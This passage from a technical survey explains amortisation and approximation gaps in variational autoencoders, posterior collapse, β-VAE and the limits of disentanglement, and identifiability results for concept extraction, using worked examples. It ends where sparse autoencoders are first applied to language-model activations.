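An amortisation gap can occur without an approximation gap. Suppose a single concept c is drawn from N(0, 1) and z is c plus independent noise from N(0, 1). The posterior over c is N(z/2, ½), so the Gaussian family has no approximation gap. If a poorly trained encoder returns N(0.4z, ½), the amortisation gap is the divergence between these two Gaussians. Because their variances are equal, the divergence is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which is (0.1z)² / (2 × ½) = 0.01z².

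At z = 2, the log-likelihood is −2.266 and the ELBO is −2.306, so the encoder's error creates a gap of 0.04 nats. The encoder's mean is 0.8, while the posterior mean is 1. The average gap over the data, which have variance 2, is 0.02 nats.

An example with only an approximation gap has two concepts, c1 and c2, that are independent under the prior and each follow N(0, 1). The observation is their sum plus noise with unit variance, z = c1 + c2 + noise. Once z is known, a higher value of c1 makes a lower value of c2 more likely, so the concepts have a correlation of −½ under the posterior. Each has posterior mean z/3 and variance 2/3.

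The best independent Gaussian approximation keeps the right means but gives each concept variance ½, which is too confident. Its divergence from the posterior is

½ log(4/3) ≈ 0.14 nats,

whatever the value of z. An encoder that returned this approximation for every observation would have no amortisation gap, and a larger network could not reduce the remaining 0.14 nats. Only a family that allows correlated concepts could.

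### How large the gaps were in practice

Cremer and colleagues trained VAEs with 50 concepts each on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a version of CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) reduced to one bit per colour channel. For each dataset, they trained one model with an independent Gaussian encoder and one with a more flexible encoder, which passes Gaussian draws through a series of invertible transformations and can represent posteriors that are correlated or have several peaks.

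To find q*, they froze the decoder and optimised the approximate posterior afresh for each image, starting from the prior. They estimated log P(z) by annealed importance sampling, which moves samples gradually from the prior to the posterior, and used 10,000 intermediate distributions. Because this took a lot of computation, they used only 1,000 training images from each of the first two datasets and 100 photographs from the third. A check on simulated images suggested that the likelihood estimates were accurate to 0.1 nats for the first two datasets and 1 nat for the third.

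| Data | Encoder family | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 |

With Gaussian encoders, amortisation accounted for about half of the error on digits and 72% on photographs. The flexible posterior family removed most of the approximation gap on photographs but left a larger amortisation gap. Widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the Gaussian model's amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST.

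Another experiment by Cremer and colleagues is closer to a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder is typically a single layer. They took a decoder trained on MNIST, discarded its encoder and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. Fixing the decoder also fixed the true posterior. The Gaussian encoder had an amortisation gap of 43.22 nats and an approximation gap of only 1.91 nats. Good Gaussian approximations therefore existed for these images, but the linear encoder did not produce them.

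Replacing the Gaussian family with a flexible one reduced that amortisation gap to about 13 nats. The transformations were meant to represent complicated posteriors, but their parameters also made the encoder more powerful. Cremer and colleagues concluded that some gains other researchers had credited to richer families may have come from better amortisation.

A more powerful encoder can overfit. The larger encoder did so on images of clothing, where its held-out ELBO was clearly below that of the flexible model, although the two decoders fitted the images about equally well. Rezende and colleagues had already found that inference on new data was inaccurate unless they added noise to the encoder during training. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for limiting the encoder, on the grounds that this can also keep the generative model from overfitting. The trade-off is doubtful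 for concept extraction, because a restricted encoder may help a model predict new data while giving less accurate answers about the concepts behind any one observation.

### Letting the encoder correct itself

The simplest way to reduce the amortisation gap is to use the encoder's output as a first guess and improve it by gradient ascent on the ELBO. Ordinary gradient ascent can take many steps, however, and depends on a well-chosen step size. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, trained a network to make the corrections instead. If λ stands for the means and variances of the current approximate posterior, each step is

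λ ← f(∇L, λ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the ELBO with respect to λ, and f is a network shared by all observations. Training adjusts f so that a small number of steps reaches a high ELBO.

In the one-concept example, the gradient with respect to the encoder's mean m is (z − m) − m, which is the error in reconstructing the observation minus the distance from the prior mean. At z = 2, the poor encoder starts from m = 0.8, so the gradient is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Adding half of this to m gives the exact posterior mean of 1. The network f has to learn such corrections for models where the right step size varies from place to place.

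Marino and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, an ordinary encoder is a special case of an iterative encoder, one that takes a single step from a fixed starting point. In sparse coding, LISTA's encoder was also built from a few steps of a solver, but it was trained to copy optimal codes that a conventional solver had already computed. An iterative VAE encoder doesn't need these targets because it is trained directly on the ELBO.

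With the same decoder architecture, the iterative encoder lowered the average negative log-likelihood on MNIST from 84.14 to 83.84 nats, and on CIFAR-10 from 5.82 to 5.64 bits per input dimension. The gain was larger on RCV1, a collection of news articles represented as word counts, where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 323 to 285. On MNIST, an encoder trained with 16 steps stayed stable when run for hundreds. The iterative encoder needs extra computation for every observation, which offsets part of the computation saved by amortisation.

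### When amortisation loses nothing

In the one-concept example, the posterior mean is z/2 for every observation. A linear encoder can represent this rule exactly, so the 0.04 nats came from poor training, not from sharing an encoder. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) worked out which models allow a shared encoder to do as well as a separately optimised, independent distribution for each observation.

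For a function of the observation to return the optimal distribution every time, identical observations must always have identical optimal distributions. Margossian and Blei proved that, among models with a common form for all observations, simple hierarchical models are the class that guarantees this. In such a model, each observation has its own hidden variables, which are independent of those behind other observations once the shared parameters are fixed. The VAE belongs to this class, and so does sparse coding when it treats every image patch separately.

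The required encoder can be small. In a linear model with an unknown shared offset, the encoder needs only three numbers, however much data there is. In a VAE-like model of 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images with 64 concepts, an encoder with two hidden layers of at least 64 units matched the results of optimising each image's posterior separately, and reached the same reconstruction error in about 25% less time. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but a particular network may be too small to represent it or may fail to learn it, so the theorem is consistent with the gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured. In one of Margossian and Blei's simpler examples, the result depended strongly on the random initialisation, and some runs did not converge.

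The guarantee fails for a hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends on the one before. Every observation carries some information about every state but influences each one differently, so an encoder given only part of the sequence can't always recover the best approximation. Language has this kind of dependence. If the concepts behind one word make certain concepts likely at the next, the best inference for a word depends on its neighbours as well as on its own activation. A flexible enough extractor that processes one activation at a time could in principle close the amortisation gap under a model that treats activations as independent, but that independence assumption may be wrong.

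Margossian and Blei suggest checking a trained encoder by optimising each data point's distribution separately for a few steps and seeing whether the ELBO improves. An improvement suggests an amortisation gap, although it can also mean that training stopped at a poor local optimum. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that there is no gap, because in a difficult problem the ELBO may take many steps to improve. Even an encoder that passes this test has only matched the best independent approximation, which in the two-concept example is still 0.14 nats from the exact posterior.

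### A weak encoder changes the decoder

So far the generative model has stayed fixed, but training changes it too. Since the ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus the encoder's error, the decoder can raise the ELBO either by fitting the data better or by making its posterior easier for the encoder to approximate.

In the one-concept example, suppose the model is now z = dc + noise, and d is learned from data generated with d = 1. If the encoder is fixed at the exact posterior for d = 1, the ELBO is highest at d = 1. With the encoder N(0.4z, ½), it is highest at about 0.98, and with the weaker encoder N(0.2z, ½), at 0.69. These two encoders underestimate how much the concept varies with the data, so the learned decoder gives the concept too small an effect. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) identifies this as the main concern about a large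 amortisation gap, which pulls training further from maximum likelihood.

An approximation gap can do something worse, because it can choose between models that the data do not distinguish. Let z = a c1 + b c2 + noise, and let the data have variance 3. Any a and b with a² + b² = 2 fit them perfectly. For independent Gaussian encoders, the approximation gap is

½ log[(1 + a²)(1 + b²) / (1 + a² + b²)].

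The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is 0.14 nats at a = b = 1 but zero at a = √2 and b = 0. Training on the ELBO therefore favours a model that uses only one of the two concepts. Both settings give the same likelihood, so this preference comes from the restriction on the encoder, which acts as an assumption about the concepts. The formula is symmetric in a and b, so either concept can be the unused one.

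Cremer and colleagues found the same pressure in trained networks. For each model, they measured how far the true posterior was from the nearest independent Gaussian. On MNIST, the distance was 1.43 nats for the model trained with a Gaussian encoder and 24.60 for the one trained with a flexible encoder. On Fashion-MNIST, the distances were 3.06 and 35.05. The two Fashion-MNIST models fitted the training images almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −97.47 and −97.41, despite having very different posteriors over their concepts.

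The posteriors also depended on the training schedule. In these models, the weight on the entropy term rose gradually from zero to one, so training began close to a MAP method. Without this warm-up, the posteriors of the flexibly trained models were only 2.73 and 2.92 nats from a Gaussian. A larger decoder could also adapt more to its encoder. On MNIST, the approximation gap was 3.90 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers and 1.63 nats for one with four. A small approximation gap after training may therefore mean that the decoder has adapted to the encoder, not that the original restriction was harmless.

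### Posterior collapse

In the solution with b = 0, the second concept does not influence the observation, so its posterior equals its prior, and the encoder returns the same distribution for it for every input. Researchers call this posterior collapse. It can affect one concept or all of them, and a VAE whose concepts have all collapsed may still model its data well.

The ELBO explains why powerful decoders are prone to this. A text decoder that predicts each word from the words before it can often do well without any hidden concepts. If the concepts don't improve the reconstruction, encoding them only adds the penalty KL(q ‖ Q), which the encoder can reduce to zero by always returning the prior.

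Many explanations attributed collapse to neural networks or approximate inference. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that neither is necessary for it. They call a latent variable non-identifiable at a given setting of the model's parameters if the probability of the observed data is the same for every value of the variable. The exact posterior then equals the prior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a constant. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, that probability must be constant, so collapse and this kind of non-identifiability are equivalent.

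The definition concerns one fitted model, whereas identifiability in the wider sense compares different models that fit equally well. In an example from Wang and colleagues that connects the two, the data come from two well-separated clusters, and the model has a hidden variable for cluster membership followed by a fully flexible decoder. In one solution, each value of the variable produces one of the real clusters. In another, both values produce the whole mixture, so membership carries no information. Both solutions reach the maximum likelihood, but only the second has collapsed.

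Their remedy was to make the decoder injective, so that different concept values always give different distributions of data. They built such decoders from gradients of convex functions and compared them with ordinary VAEs, counting a concept as active if its posterior mean varied noticeably across the data. On Fashion-MNIST, the active share rose from 10% to 100%, and the log-likelihood on held-out data improved from −258.8 to −242.3. On text from Yahoo, the active share rose from zero to 80%, but the log-likelihood barely changed, from −519.7 to −519.5, so the ordinary VAE had fit the text almost as well with no active concepts.

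Injectivity rules out exact collapse but not near-collapse. If z is c plus noise with variance 9, each value of c gives a different distribution over z, yet the posterior variance of c is 0.9, close to its prior variance of 1. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear Gaussian model. They used an accurate sampling method instead of an encoder, and the posterior approached the prior as they increased the noise.

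Wang and colleagues' theorem also describes the collapsed state without explaining why training ends there. They attribute collapse mainly to the model and the data, but in the two-concept example these allow both a = b = 1 and the collapsed solution, and the independent encoder favours collapse. They acknowledge that an overly restrictive variational family can also make the approximate posterior collapse when the exact one has not, a case their theorem doesn't cover. An injective decoder ensures that the concepts affect the output but doesn't make them unique, since other models with different concepts may fit equally well.

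### Sparse coding with a posterior

A decoder with an overcomplete dictionary cannot be injective, because many different codes decode to the same point. Barello, Charles and Pillow (2018) nevertheless applied the VAE to sparse coding in *Sparse-Coding Variational Auto-Encoders*. They kept Olshausen and Field's generative model, with its sparse prior and overcomplete dictionary, added a deep encoder that returns a distribution over codes, and trained both on the ELBO. In a 2024 version, Geadah, Barello and colleagues present the method as addressing two limitations of Olshausen and Field's original: it required a separate minimisation to find the code for each patch, and it ignored uncertainty about the code when fitting the dictionary.

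Taking uncertainty into account changes how the dictionary learns. For an encoder with independent concepts, the average squared reconstruction error is

‖z − Dμ‖² + Σ σᵢ² ‖dᵢ‖²,

where dᵢ is atom i. The second term, absent from the MAP objective, is the penalty on long atoms that Olshausen had derived in 1996. The entropy term prevents training from escaping it by shrinking every σᵢ to zero.

Using a MAP estimate instead of the exact posterior also changes the conclusion about a single observation, because it leaves out the uncertainty. Suppose that a concept's value c has a Laplace prior with b = 1, and that the observation z is c plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. At z = 0.5, the MAP estimate is exactly zero, which a user would read as "concept absent". The exact posterior has mean 0.24 and standard deviation 0.70, and gives a 63% probability that c is positive.

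With a Laplace prior, however, codes drawn from the posterior are never exactly zero. In *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding*, Fallah and Rozell (2022) object that the method of Barello and colleagues does not explicitly learn sparse features. They draw values from a Laplace or Gaussian distribution and apply a soft threshold, as ISTA does, so that small values become exactly zero. For a Laplace distribution, the result follows a spike-and-slab distribution, which has a nonzero probability of exactly zero and a continuous distribution over other values. If the Laplace distribution is centred on zero with scale b, a threshold of 2.3b sets 90% of draws to zero, and the rest follow the original Laplace distribution. The encoder can then express both how likely a concept is to be present and how strong it would be.

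## From disentangled representations to identifiability guarantees, 2017–2022

An injective decoder does not make the concepts unique, so something else has to select them, and for several years researchers hoped that the prior would. The standard VAE's prior treats concepts as independent. If the real factors behind a set of images, such as an object's position, size and colour, are also independent, training might match each concept to one factor. This goal is called disentanglement, and it requires each learned concept to respond to one real factor and stay nearly constant when the others change.

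### β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, pursued this goal by adding a single number to the ELBO. Their network maximises

E[log K(z | c)] − β KL(q ‖ Q),

which is the ordinary ELBO when β = 1. They derived it from a constrained problem, in which the network must reconstruct the data as well as possible while the encoder's distribution stays within a fixed distance of the prior. Values of β above one limit how much information a code can carry about its observation. Because the prior treats the concepts as independent, Higgins and colleagues expected the penalty to push the codes towards independence as well. They hypothesised that the most economical code for data with independent factors would give each factor its own concept.

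The larger penalty also changes the inference. Take the model z = dc + noise, with c and the noise both of variance one, and suppose the data have variance 2, so that maximum likelihood gives d = 1. For a fixed decoder, the encoder that maximises the new objective gives the posterior of a model with noise variance β instead of one. With β = 4 and z = 2, its mean is 0.4, while the true posterior mean is 1. If training also adjusts d, the best value satisfies d² = 2 − β, so d falls to zero and the model loses the concept once β reaches 2. A β-VAE therefore drops concepts that explain too little of the variance. Higgins and colleagues saw the same tendency in images: a high β could blur the reconstructions and lose factors that change few pixels.

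Their main test used 737,280 small images of a heart, an oval or a square, one for each combination of shape, horizontal and vertical position, size and rotation. To score an encoder, they generated pairs of images that shared the value of one factor and differed at random in the others. They averaged the absolute differences between the two images' codes over many pairs, and trained a linear classifier to predict from this average which factor the pairs shared. If one concept tracks size alone, it will barely differ between images of equal size, so the classifier can easily identify size as the shared factor.

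| Representation | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN, trained with partial labels | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN, an adversarially trained generator | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.1% |
| Linear independent component analysis | 42.0% |

The β-VAE paper evaluated the learned concepts on photographs of faces and rendered images of chairs by changing them one at a time and looking at the decoded images. A β-VAE separated two unlabelled factors, the width of a chair and the style of its legs, while an ordinary VAE mixed them.

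These results are strong, but the data fit the assumption perfectly because the shapes fill a complete grid, which makes their factors independent by construction. Accuracy rose and then fell as β increased, and the sharpest reconstructions often came with mixed concepts, so neither reconstruction nor likelihood could guide the choice of β. Higgins and colleagues chose it using labels where they had them and otherwise by inspecting the decoded images. They acknowledged that the learned concepts were not guaranteed to match factors that people find intuitive, although they found such matches very common.

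### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't provide this guarantee. For any vector c of two or more independent concepts that has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(c) has the same distribution as c, even though almost everywhere each entry of f(c) depends on every entry of c.

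For any generative model with such a prior, there is a second model that uses the same prior but applies the inverse of f before the decoder. Both models generate the same distribution of observations, so a method that receives only observations cannot determine which model produced them. But a representation that perfectly disentangles the first model's concepts completely entangles the second's.

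The proof constructs f in four steps.

1. Replace each concept by its percentile, which makes all of them uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert the percentiles into values of a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. This is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

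For example, let "size" and "brightness" be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and rotate by 45 degrees in the third step. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays put, but (0.9, 0.5) moves to (0.82, 0.82). Increasing the size alone raises both new concepts. The new concepts are also independent and uniform, so both pairs pass a test for independence.

The same argument applies to β-VAE. If the encoder can represent any distribution, we can rotate the concepts and adjust both networks to match without changing the reconstruction term or the KL penalty, so increasing β alone can't select one rotation.

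The restriction on the encoder can, however, favour one rotation of the concepts over others, as it did in the model z = a c1 + b c2. Suppose that two concepts have standard Gaussian priors and a linear decoder with the atoms "red", (1, 0), and "cherry", (1, 1)/√2, plus a little noise of equal variance in each coordinate. Because these atoms overlap, an encoder that treats the concepts as independent has an approximation gap of about 0.35 nats. One rotation of the concepts removes the gap by making the atoms orthogonal, with the first halfway between "red" and "cherry" and the second at right angles to it. The likelihood is the same for every rotation, so the ELBO is highest for these blended concepts. If the true atoms had been orthogonal and of different lengths, maximising the ELBO would have recovered them. Success on one dataset may therefore depend on how the factors happen to affect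 the pixels.

Locatello and colleagues concluded that a disentanglement method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. Assumptions about the model make training settle on particular concepts, and assumptions about the data make those concepts the true ones. Their theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real data may have more structure, so they did not conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice.

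### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods on seven image datasets. They trained each method on each dataset with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten concepts and the same network architecture. Four of the datasets were existing collections of simple shapes, toys and cars, and the other three added random colours, noise or backgrounds to the shapes.

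All six methods add a penalty or constraint to the VAE objective. The first is β-VAE, and the second is a variant from *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* that gradually increases the amount of information the code may carry. The other four act on the aggregated posterior, which is the encoder's output averaged over the whole dataset. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise its total correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the concepts are independent. The two versions of DIP-VAE penalise correlations between concepts directly.

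Stronger penalties generally made codes sampled from the encoder less correlated, which was their immediate aim. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the representation, and the means generally became more correlated, except in one version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises correlation between them. The noise added in sampling can hide this correlation. For example, if two means each have variance 0.1 and their covariance is 0.09, their correlation is 0.9. If independent noise then raises each variance to 1, the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.09.

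The choice of method affected disentanglement scores less than the methods' designers had hoped. A regression on the training objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, on average. Adding the regularisation strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. In many cases, the seed made enough difference for a run with a poor setting to outscore one with a good setting. No method was consistently best across datasets and scores.

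Users cannot identify the good runs with the disentanglement scores, because all of these require knowledge of the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested measures that don't require it, including the reconstruction error, the ELBO and the total correlation, and found no clear relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and regularisation strength on one dataset and reusing them elsewhere. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9%, close to chance, when the score changed too.

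The scores are another source of uncertainty. All but one were correlated with each other, but the strength of the correlation depended on the dataset. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores sometimes use different definitions of disentanglement and differ systematically in how they estimate it. Higher scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier could learn the factors from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues urged caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

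The experiments and the theorem support each other only loosely. The theorem concerns models that fit the data distribution exactly, and it would hold even if every seed led to the same entangled concepts. Results could vary between seeds because training reached different but equally good solutions, or because some runs stopped at worse ones, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the study found that nobody could train one of these models on these datasets without labels and know that its concepts were right.

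### Why linear mixing is easier

The rotation in the proof had been familiar for decades in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent signals from their mixtures. In linear ICA, the observation is z = Gc, where G is an unknown invertible matrix and c is a vector of independent concepts.

The Gaussian is the prior for which identification fails. If the concepts are standard Gaussians, z is Gaussian with covariance GGᵀ. Replacing G by GR, where R is any rotation, gives the same covariance and therefore the same data distribution. Squires and Ravikumar use this linear Gaussian model to illustrate a concept extractor, which here is the inverse of G. Each rotation gives a different inverse, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

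With other distributions, a rotation leaves a trace. Suppose two independent concepts have variance one and the same excess kurtosis κ, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is zero for a Gaussian. Rotating them by an angle θ gives two new concepts that are always uncorrelated, but the covariance of their squares is

(κ/2) sin²(2θ).

For Gaussian concepts, this covariance is zero at every angle. For Laplace concepts, κ is 3, so the covariance is 1.5 at 45 degrees, and a large value of one new concept makes a large value of the other more likely. The covariance is then zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation just reorders the concepts or changes their signs.

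ICA can therefore first transform the data linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, which leaves only a rotation unknown, and then find the rotation that makes the coordinates independent. Comon proved in 1994 that this identifies the concepts up to order, sign and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. Sparse coding uses a Laplace prior to favour sparse codes. When there are no more atoms than dimensions, the prior's non-Gaussian shape also makes the dictionary identifiable.

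The guarantee does not cover images whose factors affect the pixels nonlinearly. Moving a shape across an image, for instance, does not add a fixed pattern to its pixels. This may explain why linear ICA had the lowest score in Higgins and colleagues' test, below even raw pixels.

### Independence under nonlinear mixing

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that with nonlinear mixing, independence places almost no restriction on the concepts. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) restate this theorem in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*: any random vector can be transformed into one whose components are independent standard Gaussians, the first of which is the original first component on a different scale.

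The construction handles one variable at a time. If the data are people's heights and weights, the first concept could be height and the second a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. These concepts are independent, because people of each height are spread evenly across the percentiles, and together they determine both measurements. But the construction could equally start with weight and use the height percentile among people of that weight. Applied to images, the method could make any chosen pixel an independent concept, which Khemakhem and colleagues call absurd.

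Changing the prior does not make the concepts identifiable if the decoder can be any nonlinear function. For any prior, one can transform the concepts into independent Gaussians, rotate them and transform them back, which mixes them without changing their joint distribution. To guarantee identifiability, researchers had to give the model more information or restrict its decoder.

### An observed auxiliary variable

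The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues assumes that each observation comes with additional information, a second observed variable u such as a time index, a class label or the previous data point in a series. The concepts must be independent once u is known, and their distributions must change with u. The decoder has the form z = f(c) + noise, with the same f for every u.

This helps because any alternative set of concepts must fit the model for every value of u. Suppose two Gaussian concepts have mean zero and variances (1, 1) in the first context, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. A rotation by 45 degrees leaves the concepts independent in the first context but gives them a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 in the other two. The model requires independence in every context, so it excludes this rotation.

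The formal result assumes an exponential-family prior. For each concept i,

Q(cᵢ | u) = mᵢ(cᵢ) exp[Σ Tᵢⱼ(cᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)] / Nᵢ(u), with the sum running over j from 1 to k.

The functions Tᵢⱼ are called sufficient statistics. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, they are cᵢ and cᵢ², so k = 2. The weights λᵢⱼ depend on u but mᵢ does not, and Nᵢ makes the total probability one.

The first theorem has four main conditions. The decoder function f must be injective. The characteristic function of the noise, its Fourier transform, must be nonzero almost everywhere, so that the effect of the noise can in principle be removed. The sufficient statistics must be differentiable and must not duplicate each other. Finally, the variability condition requires that, with n concepts, there are nk + 1 values of u for which the nk differences λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

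If two models in this class fit the data equally well, then their sufficient statistics are related by

T(c) = A T′(c′) + b,

where c and c′ are the concepts that the two models assign to the same noise-free observation, A is an invertible matrix and b is a constant vector. The proof first removes the noise and then takes the logarithm of the data density in each context. Subtracting the logarithm for u₀ cancels every term that does not depend on u, including the one that describes how f stretches space. This leaves nk linear equations in the sufficient statistics, and the variability condition makes them solvable.

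The matrix A could still mix the concepts. Further theorems rule this out for sufficiently smooth decoders if each concept has at least two sufficient statistics, or one that both rises and falls, such as c². Each learned concept is then a function of a single true concept, though the order of the concepts remains arbitrary and each may be rescaled nonlinearly. The mixing remains for a Gaussian prior in which only the means change with u, because rotating the concepts and their means together gives the same data in every context.

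In simulations with five concepts and 40 contexts of 1,000 observations each, the iVAE's concepts were matched to the true ones, and the average correlation between the pairs was above 95%. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the true concepts. The comparison mainly shows the value of u, which the other models did not receive.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy. Identifying ten concepts with changing means and variances requires at least 21 suitable contexts, and identifying 1,000 requires at least 2,001. Nobody can observe whether the true concepts are independent given u. Injectivity allows no more concepts than data dimensions, which rules out superposition. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew an earlier claim that the result covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof, although their experiments suggest that a result for discrete data may hold.

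### A mixture prior and a piecewise-affine decoder

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, proved identifiability without the auxiliary variable u. In their model, the concepts follow a mixture of Gaussians, so each observation belongs to one of several hidden groups, and the group determines the mean and covariance of its concepts. The number of groups need not be known. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning it divides the concept space into regions and applies a linear map plus a constant in each. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, have this form.

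The Gaussian mixture assumption rules out some changes to the concepts that a piecewise affine decoder would allow. Suppose a single concept is a standard Gaussian, and a new concept doubles its positive values and leaves the negative ones alone. This change is piecewise affine, so the decoder could compensate for it. But the density of the new concept drops from about 0.40 just below zero to 0.20 just above, and the density of a mixture of ordinary Gaussians has no jumps. Such kinks are therefore impossible, and only changes that are affine everywhere remain.

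Kivva and colleagues prove a series of results, with stronger assumptions at each stage.

| Assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Gaussian-mixture prior, piecewise-affine decoder with a weak injectivity condition | The prior, up to an affine transformation |
| A stronger condition on the decoder | Prior and decoder, up to an affine transformation |
| A further condition on the mixture | Both, up to the order, scale and shift of the concepts |
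| A further condition on the hidden groups | The distribution of the groups as well |

The first two results are of limited use for concept extraction because they allow any affine transformation, which can mix all the concepts. An ordinary VAE with a ReLU decoder can fall under these results, since its prior is a mixture with a single group, yet its latent space can still be rotated arbitrarily. The third result is more useful because the groups can fix the axes, much as contexts do in the iVAE. If two concepts are independent within every group and their variances change by different factors from one group to another, only the original axes keep them independent in every group.

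The theorem requires the true model to have exactly this form. Kivva and colleagues emphasise that their models can approximate any distribution, so this requirement does not reduce expressive power. But the same flexibility lets models with different concepts approximately fit the same data. With enough Gaussian groups, for example, a model that uses the raw coordinates as its concepts can approximate any data. The theorem rules out this model only if it does not fit the data exactly, and a finite dataset may not be enough to distinguish an approximate fit from an exact one.

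### A sparse decoder

In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) presented the sparse VAE, in which each observed feature depends on only a few concepts. A film's ratings may depend on a few genres, a word's frequency on a few topics, and a gene's activity on a few biological processes. Moran and colleagues proved that such models are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would reveal the true parameters. The proof relies on anchor features, which are observed features that depend on a single concept.

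For example, if the first of three features depends only on concept c1, the second only on c2, and the third on both, there are four dependencies. Rotating the concepts by 45 degrees makes every feature depend on both, which raises the total to six. The rotated model fits the data equally well but is no longer sparse.

A sparse decoder allows all the concepts to be active at once, whereas a sparse code limits how many are active but lets each one affect every coordinate. This difference matters for neural networks whose activation space has no special axes, because rotating that space leaves sparse codes as sparse as before but generally destroys the sparsity of the decoder. Moran and colleagues' assumption is natural when each coordinate has a meaning of its own, as with words, films and genes, but harder to justify for such activations.

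Moran and colleagues found meaningful factors in simulated and real data, and reported lower reconstruction error on held-out data. The scope of their theorem is less clear. They describe it as identifying the model's parameters, but Kivva and colleagues say that it identifies only the distribution of the concepts and not the decoder, which concept extraction also requires.

### From an identified model to an accurate encoder

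If the data determine the prior and the decoder up to some set of transformations, they also determine the ideal extractor up to the same transformations, but a trained encoder may still be far from it. Khemakhem and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that an iVAE recovers the true parameters, within the limits set by their identifiability theorem, under three conditions: the data are unlimited, training reaches the maximum of the ELBO over both networks, and the encoder's family of distributions contains the true posterior. The last condition allows the encoder's error to fall to zero, so maximising the ELBO becomes the same as maximising the likelihood.

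Each of these conditions can fail. The theorem assumes that training finds the best solution and does not prove that gradient ascent will find it. The third condition fails for most VAEs, including those in Khemakhem and colleagues' simulations. Their encoder modelled the concepts as independent Gaussians, but the true posterior seldom has this form when the decoder is nonlinear. The learned concepts still matched the true ones closely, so the violation did little damage in that case.

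They also used little noise, but this does not make the concepts independent under the posterior. For the overlapping atoms "red" and "cherry", the approximation gap stays near 0.35 nats however small the noise becomes. Suppose an auxiliary variable makes these two concepts identifiable because their variances change between contexts. The true concepts then have the highest likelihood, but the blended, orthogonal ones are still easier to encode. Training on the ELBO will favour the blend whenever it lowers the log-likelihood by less than 0.35 nats per observation. This happens if the variances change only slightly, even though a slight change is enough to satisfy the variability condition.

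## Sparse autoencoders on language models and their amortisation gap, 2023–2024

The iVAE's guarantee excludes superposition, which researchers trying to interpret language models expected to find. They therefore returned to the overcomplete dictionaries and sparse codes of the 1990s, applying them to the activations of trained networks instead of photographs. Unlike photographs, activations let researchers test a concept by changing its value and observing how the network's output changes.

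### From photographs to activations

Two groups published this approach within weeks of each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds its output to. It has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. A training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one GPU.

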